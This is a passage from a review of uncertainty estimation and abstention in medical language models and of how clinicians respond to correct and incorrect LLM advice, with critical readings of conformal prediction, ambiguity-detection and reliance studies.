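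A hospital could calibrate each specialty separately, but it would then have fewer cases for setting each threshold. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, point out that the guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. A hospital usually draws only one, so its answer sets may contain the right label less often than the guarantee states. They calibrated a classifier of colon tissue images many times with different cases. With 10 cases, 19% of the calibrations gave sets that contained the right label less than 85% of the time. With 200 cases, this no longer happened.

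The 19% is close to the theoretical value. With 10 cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the highest of the 10 scores. Coverage falls below 85% if all 10 come from the lowest 85% of scores, which has a probability of $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. In theory, 99 cases typically give coverage between 83% and 95%. A couple of hundred marked cases per specialty is therefore a sensible minimum, and a hospital that cannot collect that many should not tell its doctors that the sets are 90% reliable.

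A threshold is reliable only if new cases resemble those used to set it. One that a clinic sets during the influenza season can fail in July because the mix of cases has changed, and a corrected confidence score can fail for the same reason.

Free text poses a more basic problem because the procedure needs a list of candidates to score. One could apply it to the next token, since the model gives every token a probability. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with a 90% target. The sets contained the right token 91.2% of the time, but they held 847 tokens on average, too many to be useful to a reader. For a written diagnosis, the software first has to produce a short list of candidates, for example by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning. Grouping mistakes carry over into the set, and the right diagnosis cannot enter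 the set if it never appears among the samples.

### Coverage on clinical questions

Testoni and Calixto tested three models on 870 questions from six common specialties, with 320 calibration questions per specialty. They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the sets should contain the right option.

| Model | Coverage | Average set size | Most common answer right | Right option in at least one of 20 samples |
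|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 | 89.7% | 98.3% |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 | 79.9% | 96.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 1.08 | 82.7% | 95.4% |

OpenBioLLM gained the most from the method. Its top answer was right only 80% of the time, but adding a second option when its sampled answers differed raised coverage by ten percentage points. A doctor using this model would see more than one option fairly often, and would have good reason to look at the alternatives.

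Llama-3.1 missed the target in every specialty and on every type of question. With 870 questions, chance should move coverage by only about two points either way, so the 4.5-point shortfall is a real failure. Testoni and Calixto attribute it to overconfidence and to poor generalisation from the calibration questions to the test questions. The model's threshold was 0.65, so an option entered the set only if at least 7 of the 20 answers chose it. A set could therefore hold at most two options, and could be empty if the answers were spread widely enough. The model had performed well on semantic entropy, so a hospital can't assume that a model with well-calibrated scores will also produce reliable sets.

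The results by specialty are less certain. OpenBioLLM's coverage was 86.2% in infectious diseases and 92.4% in cardiology, but each specialty had only about 145 questions, so the gap could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek's coverage was above 90% in every specialty.

### Deciding when not to answer

Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when uncertainty is too high. Usually, the software shows answers whose confidence reaches a cut-off and withholds the rest. In the invented example below, a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong.

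| Cut-off | Answers shown | Errors let through | Error rate among shown answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 13 | 14% | 3 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 9 | 11% | 9 |
| 0.8 | 65 | 5 | 8% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 2 | 5% | 42 |

Each increase in the cut-off in the table requires more reviews per error caught than the one before. A cut-off of 0.6 sends 10 cases to a person and catches 7 errors. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 sends another 25 cases and catches only 3 more errors, or about eight reviews per error. That much reviewing may be worthwhile for chemotherapy doses but not for reading suggestions. Even the strictest cut-off misses two errors, because the model assigned high confidence to those answers.

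The trade-off between withholding answers and reducing errors depends on discrimination, which is how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. If 20 of 100 answers were wrong and the score ranked them no better than chance, withholding 60 would on average leave 8 errors among the 40 shown, and the error rate would still be 20%.

Software could also answer only when the conformal set holds a single option. But 90% coverage is an average over sets of all sizes, so it doesn't mean that 90% of those single answers are right. If larger sets contain the right option more often than single-option sets do, single answers are right less often than that average, and a hospital would have to measure their accuracy separately.

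A simpler approach is to include an option to decline in the prompt. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, took questions from US licensing exams and from Amboss and gave each one an option to decline. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to make a second version of each question by removing details needed to reach the answer. They measured uncertainty by the size of the conformal set.

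Removing essential details made the answer sets only slightly larger. Adding an option to abstain enlarged them much more, though this may be partly because there was one more option to include. Worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning hardly changed how often models abstained. Turning on reasoning mode in Qwen models made them slightly more accurate but slightly less likely to abstain.

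Human reviewers then judged that declining was the right response to 78% of a sample of the questions with missing details. The model declined in only 13% of the cases where it should have. When it did decline, the reviewers agreed 71% of the time, but if it had declined at random, its refusals would have been right about 78% of the time. Machcha and colleagues are therefore too generous in concluding that the model rarely abstains without need. The percentages fit a sample of 49 cases with seven abstentions, so they are very imprecise, but they provide no evidence that the model chose the right cases to decline.

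### When the right option is missing

In *When Confidence Fails*, published in August 2026, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The other options were all wrong, so a model could avoid an error only by choosing the new one. Each model also stated its confidence, and the researchers counted a wrong answer with confidence above 0.8 as a confident error.

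| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean stated confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 19.2% | 0.69 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 38.2% | 0.86 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 36.8% | 0.87 | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 15.6% | 0.97 | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 23.8% | 1.00 | 76.0% |

When the correct option was removed, all five models abstained less than 40% of the time. GPT-5, the newest and most accurate, abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but only about 23% of its wrong answers had a stated confidence above 0.8, compared with about 69% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5's mean confidence fell from 0.81 on the original questions to 0.69 on the altered ones, so its stated confidence responded to the change even when it still chose an answer instead of abstaining.

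A hospital that compared the models only on abstention would prefer GPT-4o. But if its software withheld every answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 or less, it would let through fewer than half as many errors on these questions with GPT-5 as with GPT-4o. The same rule would probably also withhold many of GPT-5's correct answers, because its average confidence on ordinary questions was barely above 0.8.

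Llama shows why the choice of score matters. It stated a confidence of 0.97 on average, while the token probability of the option it chose averaged 0.28, hardly more than the 0.25 of a blind guess among four. A cut-off on token probability would have caught most of these answers. (The study's figures for Llama are slightly inconsistent, with more confident errors than errors in total.)

The test probably makes the models look worse than they are, because removing an option doesn't remove any information about the patient. A model that can work out the diagnosis from the description may reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false and pick the nearest remaining option. A stronger model would do this more often, which might explain part of GPT-5's low rate. An option such as "none of these" would have been fairer.

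A similar problem affects the study's other experiment, in which the researchers kept the correct option but added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. No details had been removed, so the warnings were misleading and a model had little reason to become less confident. Confidence hardly changed, which Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat as a failure to recognise uncertainty. The strongest warning did reduce confident errors, from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o and from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

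### Asking instead of answering

Abstaining protects the patient from a wrong answer but leaves the doctor's question unresolved. If a doctor asks for an anticoagulant dose without giving the patient's kidney function, neither using a better model nor sampling more answers can supply the missing value, so the useful reply is to ask for it. Such gaps are common. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 32 US primary care clinics in which clinical information was missing in 13.6% of visits.

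The software first has to notice that the question is incomplete, and the confidence scores described so far are poor at this. A model can answer a vague question the same way every time because it silently assumes a typical patient. *Mind the Ambiguity*, published in January 2026, therefore measures aleatoric uncertainty separately, before the model writes anything. Its authors had GPT-4o rewrite clear exam questions as vague ones by leaving out details, using broader terms or adding mild contradictions. They then trained a small classifier, AU-Probe, to distinguish the two versions from the model's internal numbers at the last token of the question. Writing these numbers as a vector $\mathbf{a}$, the ambiguity score is

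$$\hat{u} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b)}}$$

where training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. If the score exceeds 0.5, the software asks for clarification. Otherwise the model answers. A lower cut-off catches more vague questions but also interrupts people who have asked clear ones.

In one example, a user asks how to treat a red, itchy rash on the arm. The uncertainty score is 0.82, so the software prompts the user for their age, other symptoms, medicines and recent exposures. The user replies that the rash appeared the previous day, after they tried a new scented lotion, and that they have no fever or swelling. The score falls to 0.39, and the model suggests an allergic reaction as the cause and hydrocortisone cream as the treatment.

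On four open models, AU-Probe separated vague questions from clear ones with an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00. Semantic entropy scored between 0.45 and 0.62 and took 10 to 26 seconds per question, while the probe took about one second. When the researchers replaced each flagged question with its clear original, as if the user had clarified it, accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points on average.

Those figures overstate how well the method works. GPT-4o wrote all the vague questions, and the probe may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. Every question in the accuracy test was vague, so software that asked for clarification every time would have scored best, and the test did not penalise unnecessary questions. The simulated user always supplied the right details, whereas a real doctor may not have them yet. Like other probes, AU-Probe doesn't work with closed chatbots, and it cannot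 detect when a clearly worded question contains a wrong fact.

### Tracing doubt to words in the question

The request in the rash example is close to a standard checklist, but a doctor would prefer one question about the detail that matters most. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, May 2026) proposes ShaQ, a method intended to find this detail. One LLM picks out the ambiguous phrases in the input, and another writes several possible clarifications of each. The model then answers the question under every combination of clarifications, and the software groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy. A phrase matters if clarifying it makes the answers agree more.

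Two phrases can interact, because clarifying one may settle the other. ShaQ handles this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the phrases and the payoff $v$ is the reduction in entropy. With two phrases, the share of phrase 1 is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\{1\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

which is the average of what it contributes when clarified first and when clarified second.

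Suppose a doctor asks, "Can she have the usual dose with her kidneys as they are?" and the model's answers have an entropy of 0.90 nats. Clarifying "the usual dose" alone lowers it by 0.20, clarifying "her kidneys as they are" alone lowers it by 0.50, and clarifying both lowers it by 0.80. The dose's share is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.25, and the kidneys' share is 0.55, so the software should ask about the kidneys first. The two shares add up to 0.80, and the other 0.10 nats remain even after both phrases are clarified.

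ShaQ needs only the text of the answers, so it works with closed models. On AmbigQA, a set of general questions, it distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for semantic entropy. On AmbiEnt, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 0.78, compared with 0.58. The AmbigQA result is modest, and neither dataset is medical.

The medical evidence consists of examples from simulated interviews in which physicians played both doctor and patient. In one, ShaQ marked "pretty dark" in a patient's description of phlegm, which could mean infected or bloodstained, and the doctor's next question was whether there was blood in it. In another, it marked a statement that someone had first noted a fever the day before, and the patient then explained that the fever had lasted several days. A good clinician would ask about both, but a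 few chosen examples don't show how often ShaQ marks the wrong phrase. The amount of computation also rises quickly with the number of ambiguous phrases. Five phrases with two clarifications each give 32 combinations, and the model has to answer several times for each.

### Training a model to recognise missing evidence

ShaQ can only query words that are in the text. A missing test result has no words to mark, so software needs information about what evidence a diagnosis requires. Zhou and colleagues built this information into ConfiDx, a set of four open models with 70 billion parameters each. They collected official diagnostic criteria for diseases of the heart, liver and hormonal system, and marked the evidence for each criterion in real hospital notes. They then deleted some of that evidence from half of the notes. They trained the models to name the most likely disease, explain it,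 judge whether the evidence was sufficient and, if not, explain what was missing.

In one note, a patient appeared to have acute liver failure, but the note did not establish that the patient had no earlier cirrhosis, as the criteria require. ConfiDx gave acute liver failure as the most likely diagnosis, with a warning that the patient might instead have long-standing cirrhosis that had suddenly worsened. The original model's diagnosis was wrong.

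The table gives results for recognising insufficient evidence and for explaining it. The recognition score appears to be the share of incomplete notes that a model identified as incomplete.

| Test notes | Recognition, original models | Recognition, ConfiDx | Explanation, ConfiDx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, same diseases | at most 0.06 | 0.59 to 0.66 | 0.21 to 0.25 |
| Same hospital, diseases not in training | 0.05 on average | 0.47 on average | 0.14 to 0.19 |
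| Different hospital | not comparable | 0.50 on average | 0.16 on average |

The original models almost never noticed that evidence was missing. Training improved this greatly, and much of the gain carried over to new diseases and another hospital. At that hospital, the original models scored significantly lower than ConfiDx, though the study shows their scores only in a chart. Explaining what was missing proved much harder, and ConfiDx scored no more than 0.25 even on familiar diseases. A doctor should therefore treat its warning as a reason to check the criteria herself and not rely on its explanation.

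Zhou and colleagues also compared ConfiDx with five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on 20 published case reports. When given the diagnosis and its criteria, the larger models correctly judged whether the evidence was sufficient in 45% to 65% of cases, compared with 80% to 90% for the ConfiDx models. With only 20 cases, each one changes a model's score by five percentage points, and all five larger models are now well out of date.

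Specialists then worked through 200 notes on diseases that ConfiDx had not been trained on. They entered their own diagnosis, saw the model's output and reconsidered. The researchers report that, with this help, the specialists did 10.7% better at recognising uncertainty and 26.3% better at explaining it, while their diagnostic accuracy hardly changed. In *The value of doubt*, a commentary on the study, Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026) argue from these results that such training makes LLMs more useful to clinicians.

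The study's counts suggest that ConfiDx could also help identify which specialist diagnoses to recheck, a use the study does not explore. ConfiDx disagreed with the specialists' first diagnosis in 42 of the 200 cases, and the specialists were wrong in 28 of those. They were wrong in only 10 of the 158 cases where it agreed. Rechecking just the disagreements would have covered about three-quarters of the specialists' errors, even though ConfiDx diagnosed less accurately than they did.

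ConfiDx depends on clear written criteria for each disease, and the researchers left out diseases that lack them. They also created its incomplete notes artificially, by deleting evidence that a doctor had recorded. On a ward, a result may be missing because the patient was too ill for the scan or a colleague saw no need for the test, and the rest of the note will often reflect that.

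## How clinicians respond to wrong advice from a language model

If software neither withholds a doubtful answer nor asks for missing details, the clinician has to decide whether to trust the answer. She can err by accepting bad advice (overreliance) or by rejecting good advice (underreliance). Researchers have measured both, mostly by giving physicians or medical students written cases along with advice that is sometimes wrong.

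### Why wrong advice gets through

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, which come from acting on wrong advice, from errors of omission, which come from overlooking something the tool didn't mention. Suppose an LLM diagnoses pneumonia in the woman with the hip replacement, who has an embolism, and suggests a penicillin. A doctor who accepts the diagnosis makes an error of commission. If the reply doesn't mention her penicillin allergy and the doctor doesn't check for it, the doctor makes an error of omission. The experiments described here measure errors of commission almost exclusively.

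When people explain something, their hesitation and hedging show the listener roughly how sure they are. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, argue that LLM prose lacks this signal because it is equally fluent whether the answer is right or wrong. A doctor who takes fluency as a sign of accuracy will then trust right and wrong answers alike. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible reason to expect more automation bias from LLMs, but found no study that tested it directly.

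The bias can also occur without fluent text. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, given as a category with no explanation, that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Part of the effect is probably anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it.

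Checking also takes time. In the fact-checking study by Ryan and colleagues, a clinical expert needed 18 minutes to check the claims in a model's output. At that rate, a doctor using a model that is right 95% of the time would spend about six hours checking outputs to find one error. Few doctors could do this, so when a tool is usually right, it is reasonable for them to accept some of its output unchecked. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

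### A trial with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial later published in *NEJM AI*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training protects doctors from a model's wrong advice. The 44 physicians, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources as they saw fit.

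Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
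| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These figures are averages over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician, which summarised the trial for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably even larger among those who read the flawed advice.

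The trial has no group that worked without AI, which makes the 14-point difference harder to interpret. Some physicians in the second group were presumably misled, but the group also missed correct advice that may have helped the first group. The trial therefore cannot show whether a model with errors in half its answers is worse than no model. It also has no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the problem without removing it.

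In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information from any source has this effect, and that the aim should be calibrated trust rather than general suspicion of AI. Their first point is a fair criticism of the term "automation bias" here, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The trial shows that wrong advice from an LLM lowers trained physicians' scores, but not that they deferred to it because it came from a machine.

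Calibrated trust is a sensible aim, but to know which answers to distrust, a doctor needs information that differs between right and wrong answers. A model's overall accuracy doesn't provide this.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use citations when deciding whether to change their minds. They built CORA, a system that retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook and passes them to an open model, Llama-4 Scout. The model chooses an answer and lists the passages it used.

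Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

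Chanda and colleagues used two rates to measure how well the physicians chose when to follow CORA. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when they were wrong at first and CORA was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were right at first and CORA was wrong.

$$\text{AI reliance} = \frac{110}{171} = 64.3\% \qquad \text{self-reliance} = \frac{31}{48} = 64.6\%$$

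Ideally, both would be 100%. A physician who always copied CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians in the study did neither. But they abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA disagreed with it. (The other six spoiled answers must come from cases where CORA had agreed with the physician's correct answer and she changed it anyway, perhaps because the citations looked weak.)

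Both rates changed sharply with whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept her own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A citation that seemed supportive made physicians more likely to accept good advice and much less likely to resist bad advice. The second column contains only 48 decisions, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

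It is also uncertain whether the citations changed physicians' minds, because the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have read a vague passage as support, even though they were told to judge the citation separately. Their ratings would then be partly a result of their change of mind. A randomised experiment could settle this by showing physicians the same wrong answer with different passages, or with none.

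Following an answer that seemed to be supported by a citation was usually the right choice. Among the 144 disagreements in which one side was right and a citation seemed supportive, CORA was right 121 times, or 84%. In the other 23, CORA was wrong and following it would have been a mistake. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the claim, and that physicians did not reliably notice the difference. They recommend testing software that indicates whether a source proves an answer or only matches its subject.

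### What explanations do

Earlier research gives little reason to count on doctors spotting mistakes in the reasoning when an LLM explains its answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which visual explanations did not stop systematically biased AI advice from lowering clinicians' accuracy. In another study it cites, LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. Three later experiments have reached different conclusions.

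Khanna and colleagues gave 257 medical students 15 prescribing questions each, with five options per question. The students divided 100 percentage points among the options, saw GPT-4o's advice, and then revised their estimates. Some saw only the advice, while others also saw the model's reasons.

GPT-4o was right 73% of the time. When it was right, the explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points compared with unexplained advice. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The students' certainty rose by 4.6 points even when the model was wrong. Strong students who were suitably unsure of themselves fared worst, losing 12.4 points on wrong advice.

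The explanations still helped by about 3.3 points on average across right and wrong advice. If their effects stayed the same, they would help on average with any model that was right more than about 44% of the time. Despite this average benefit, some explanations mislead clinicians, and a stronger model would not necessarily make those cases easier to spot.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran separate experiments with lay people and physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. An image classifier suggested a diagnosis for each skin photograph. Participants saw the suggestion with a confidence score alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images, or text written by GPT-4V.

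The 623 lay people had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole. When the classifier was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points with the LLM's text and 8.6 with the classifier's suggestion alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the text and 14.6 with the suggestion alone. Participants were especially likely to prefer the LLM's text to the heat map and similar images when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that people mistake well-written explanations for accurate ones.

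The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease without a list of options. The suggestion alone raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 points and the LLM's text raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Wrong suggestions hardly changed their accuracy. In Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training.

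This may be true, but the experiment could hardly have shown otherwise. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so there were very few right answers that wrong advice could change. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong one would have followed bad advice without any change in accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants, defined as those who were right only when the AI was right, among the students than among the physicians. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong suggestions on average. A physician with an accuracy of 11.5% who ignored the AI would have about a three-in-four chance of getting all of those cases wrong and being classed as deferential. The measure therefore partly reflects lack of skill, which weakens the study's finding that deferential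 participants performed worse before they saw any advice.

The LLM's text clearly helped the physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). Physicians who know when they are unsure can look something up or refer the patient.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group worked without an LLM. The others received one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

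Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group. The other two formats brought no statistically significant gain. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this:

| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
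|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first in list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases where the explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as those shown almost no explanation. They did better mainly because they accepted right diagnoses more often and because GPT-4 gave them one more right diagnosis among the 20 cases. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. It still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for the accuracy of the advice.

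The ranked list did badly. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the correct diagnosis appeared further down. Radiologists still usually chose the first diagnosis when it was wrong. Showing several answers, as conformal prediction does, may therefore not be enough to make doctors consider them all.

### Why the experiments disagree

The radiologists could check an explanation more easily than the students in the study by Khanna and colleagues. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The radiologists had an average of almost 14 years' experience and could compare each step of the reasoning with the scan. The students had scored 62% on similar questions beforehand, compared with GPT-4o's 73%, so they would often have lacked the knowledge needed to find the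 mistake.

The studies also generated their explanations differently. GPT-4V had to justify a diagnosis that a separate classifier had already made, a set-up that can easily produce plausible arguments for wrong answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may also have encouraged a confident tone. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning as it worked towards a diagnosis, so a flawed step had at least some chance of being visible.

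The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Only four of the 20 radiology cases paired a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, so about 25 radiologists made roughly 100 decisions on such cases. If the reasoning made them follow wrong advice five percentage points more often, about the size of the effect on the students' accuracy, the increase could easily go unnoticed in a sample that small. The radiology results are compatible with explanations that help overall but still do some harm when the model is wrong.

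For now, a hospital should not treat an explanation as a safeguard. Explanations are most likely to help a specialist who can check the reasoning against the evidence. But doctors often ask LLMs about topics outside their own field, where their ability to check the reasoning may be closer to the students' than to the radiologists'.

### Whether the doctor or the model answers first

One simple defence against anchoring is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the model's. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to answer before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. Seeing it first increased the share of deferential physicians, with the largest increase, 19 percentage points, for the LLM's text. The problem with the definition of deference matters less here because the order was random. But by the second round, when everyone had seen the same information, the order made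 no significant difference to accuracy.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), found no clear overall advantage to having either the AI or the clinician analyze a case first. Seventy US clinicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with theirs. They scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference easily explained by chance. The score with conventional resources alone was 75%. For the final diagnosis and next steps, however, scores were 8.9 points higher when the AI went first. Making doctors answer first may therefore protect their independence but reduce the useful help they get from the AI.

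The trial also found that the model could anchor on the clinician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the researchers checked whether the model's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It contained all three in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first and in 3% when the model had gone first. Some of this difference could have other causes, because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial. But a clinician who types "I think this is pneumonia" and gets "pneumonia" back may take it as a second opinion when the model has largely repeated the clinician's own. Software can avoid this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the clinician's.

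### Good advice that doctors reject

Distrusting a model's advice can cause more errors than trusting it too much, as it did in the study by Chanda and colleagues. Physicians failed to adopt CORA's right answer in 61 cases and gave up their own right answer for a wrong one from CORA in 17. They were right in 82.6% of the 736 decisions and would have done better by always copying CORA, which was right in about 87.5% (calculated from the study's counts). Choosing the right answer whenever either they or CORA had it would have raised their accuracy to 94%.

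Physicians were most sceptical when no citation seemed to support CORA's answer. Even then, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where one side was right. The physicians accepted its answer in only 17 of those 50. A rule to ignore every answer without a convincing citation would therefore have lost more right answers than it saved.

Everett and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic scores, even though GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. One proposed explanation was that the physicians lacked practice in prompting. An article in Medical Economics cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which found that the combination improved results when people alone were better at the task than the AI. When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI.

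These results don't justify removing the doctor, because whoever wrote the cases had already selected and recorded the relevant findings, which somebody on a ward has to notice first. The results count against general suspicion of the model's advice, which is the stronger part of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument. If the dermatology physicians had ignored CORA, they would have avoided the 23 errors it introduced but missed 110 corrections.

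Counting answers treats every mistake as equally harmful. With 110 answers corrected and 23 spoiled, CORA would be harmful overall only if the average spoiled answer did almost five times as much harm as the average corrected answer prevented. That seems unlikely for questions about rashes but is possible for anticoagulant doses, so a hospital would need to look at which errors doctors accept as well as how many. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first and then saw the AI improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and did worse in 12. Eleven of those 12 fell by a single point, but the researchers did not measure how such a drop would affect a patient.

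### From written cases to real patients

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials have used fixed written cases. With these, researchers know the right answer and can plant errors safely, but they may exaggerate the harm from wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the cases, far more than a doctor should meet in a decent product. The dermatology physicians had to answer without colleagues, textbooks or other AI tools. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, ask a pharmacist or wait for a test result, and any of these may expose a wrong suggestion.

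Experiments with written cases may also understate how often doctors follow wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues made every physician answer first and then judge each citation, which is more checking than a busy doctor is likely to do. They also used only questions for which CORA had rated its retrieved passages as sufficient, about 45% of the full set. Participants in an experiment also know that someone is watching their decisions. In daily work, a doctor may see dozens of good answers before a bad one, much as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

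Experience may not correct misplaced trust either. Vinas and colleagues (2026) gave physicians an AI system that sorted fictitious patients into two groups by how well they would respond to a treatment, but both groups responded equally. The physicians treated patients and saw the outcomes, yet they generally continued to trust the system. In a second experiment, the treatment did not work at all, and the physicians failed to notice. The system was not an LLM, but doctors who use one face a harder version of the same problem because they often never learn whether its advice was right.

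Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. To test whether physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments, the researchers compared clinical notes from consultations with and without the chatbot. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's text directly.

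That result suggests physicians were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but it does not show how they respond to wrong advice. If the chatbot was usually right, a physician who followed it and one who reasoned alone would often write similar notes. If physicians accepted only a handful of wrong suggestions, the overall pattern would not change. To measure overreliance in practice, researchers would have to identify cases where the chatbot was wrong and see what the physician did next.

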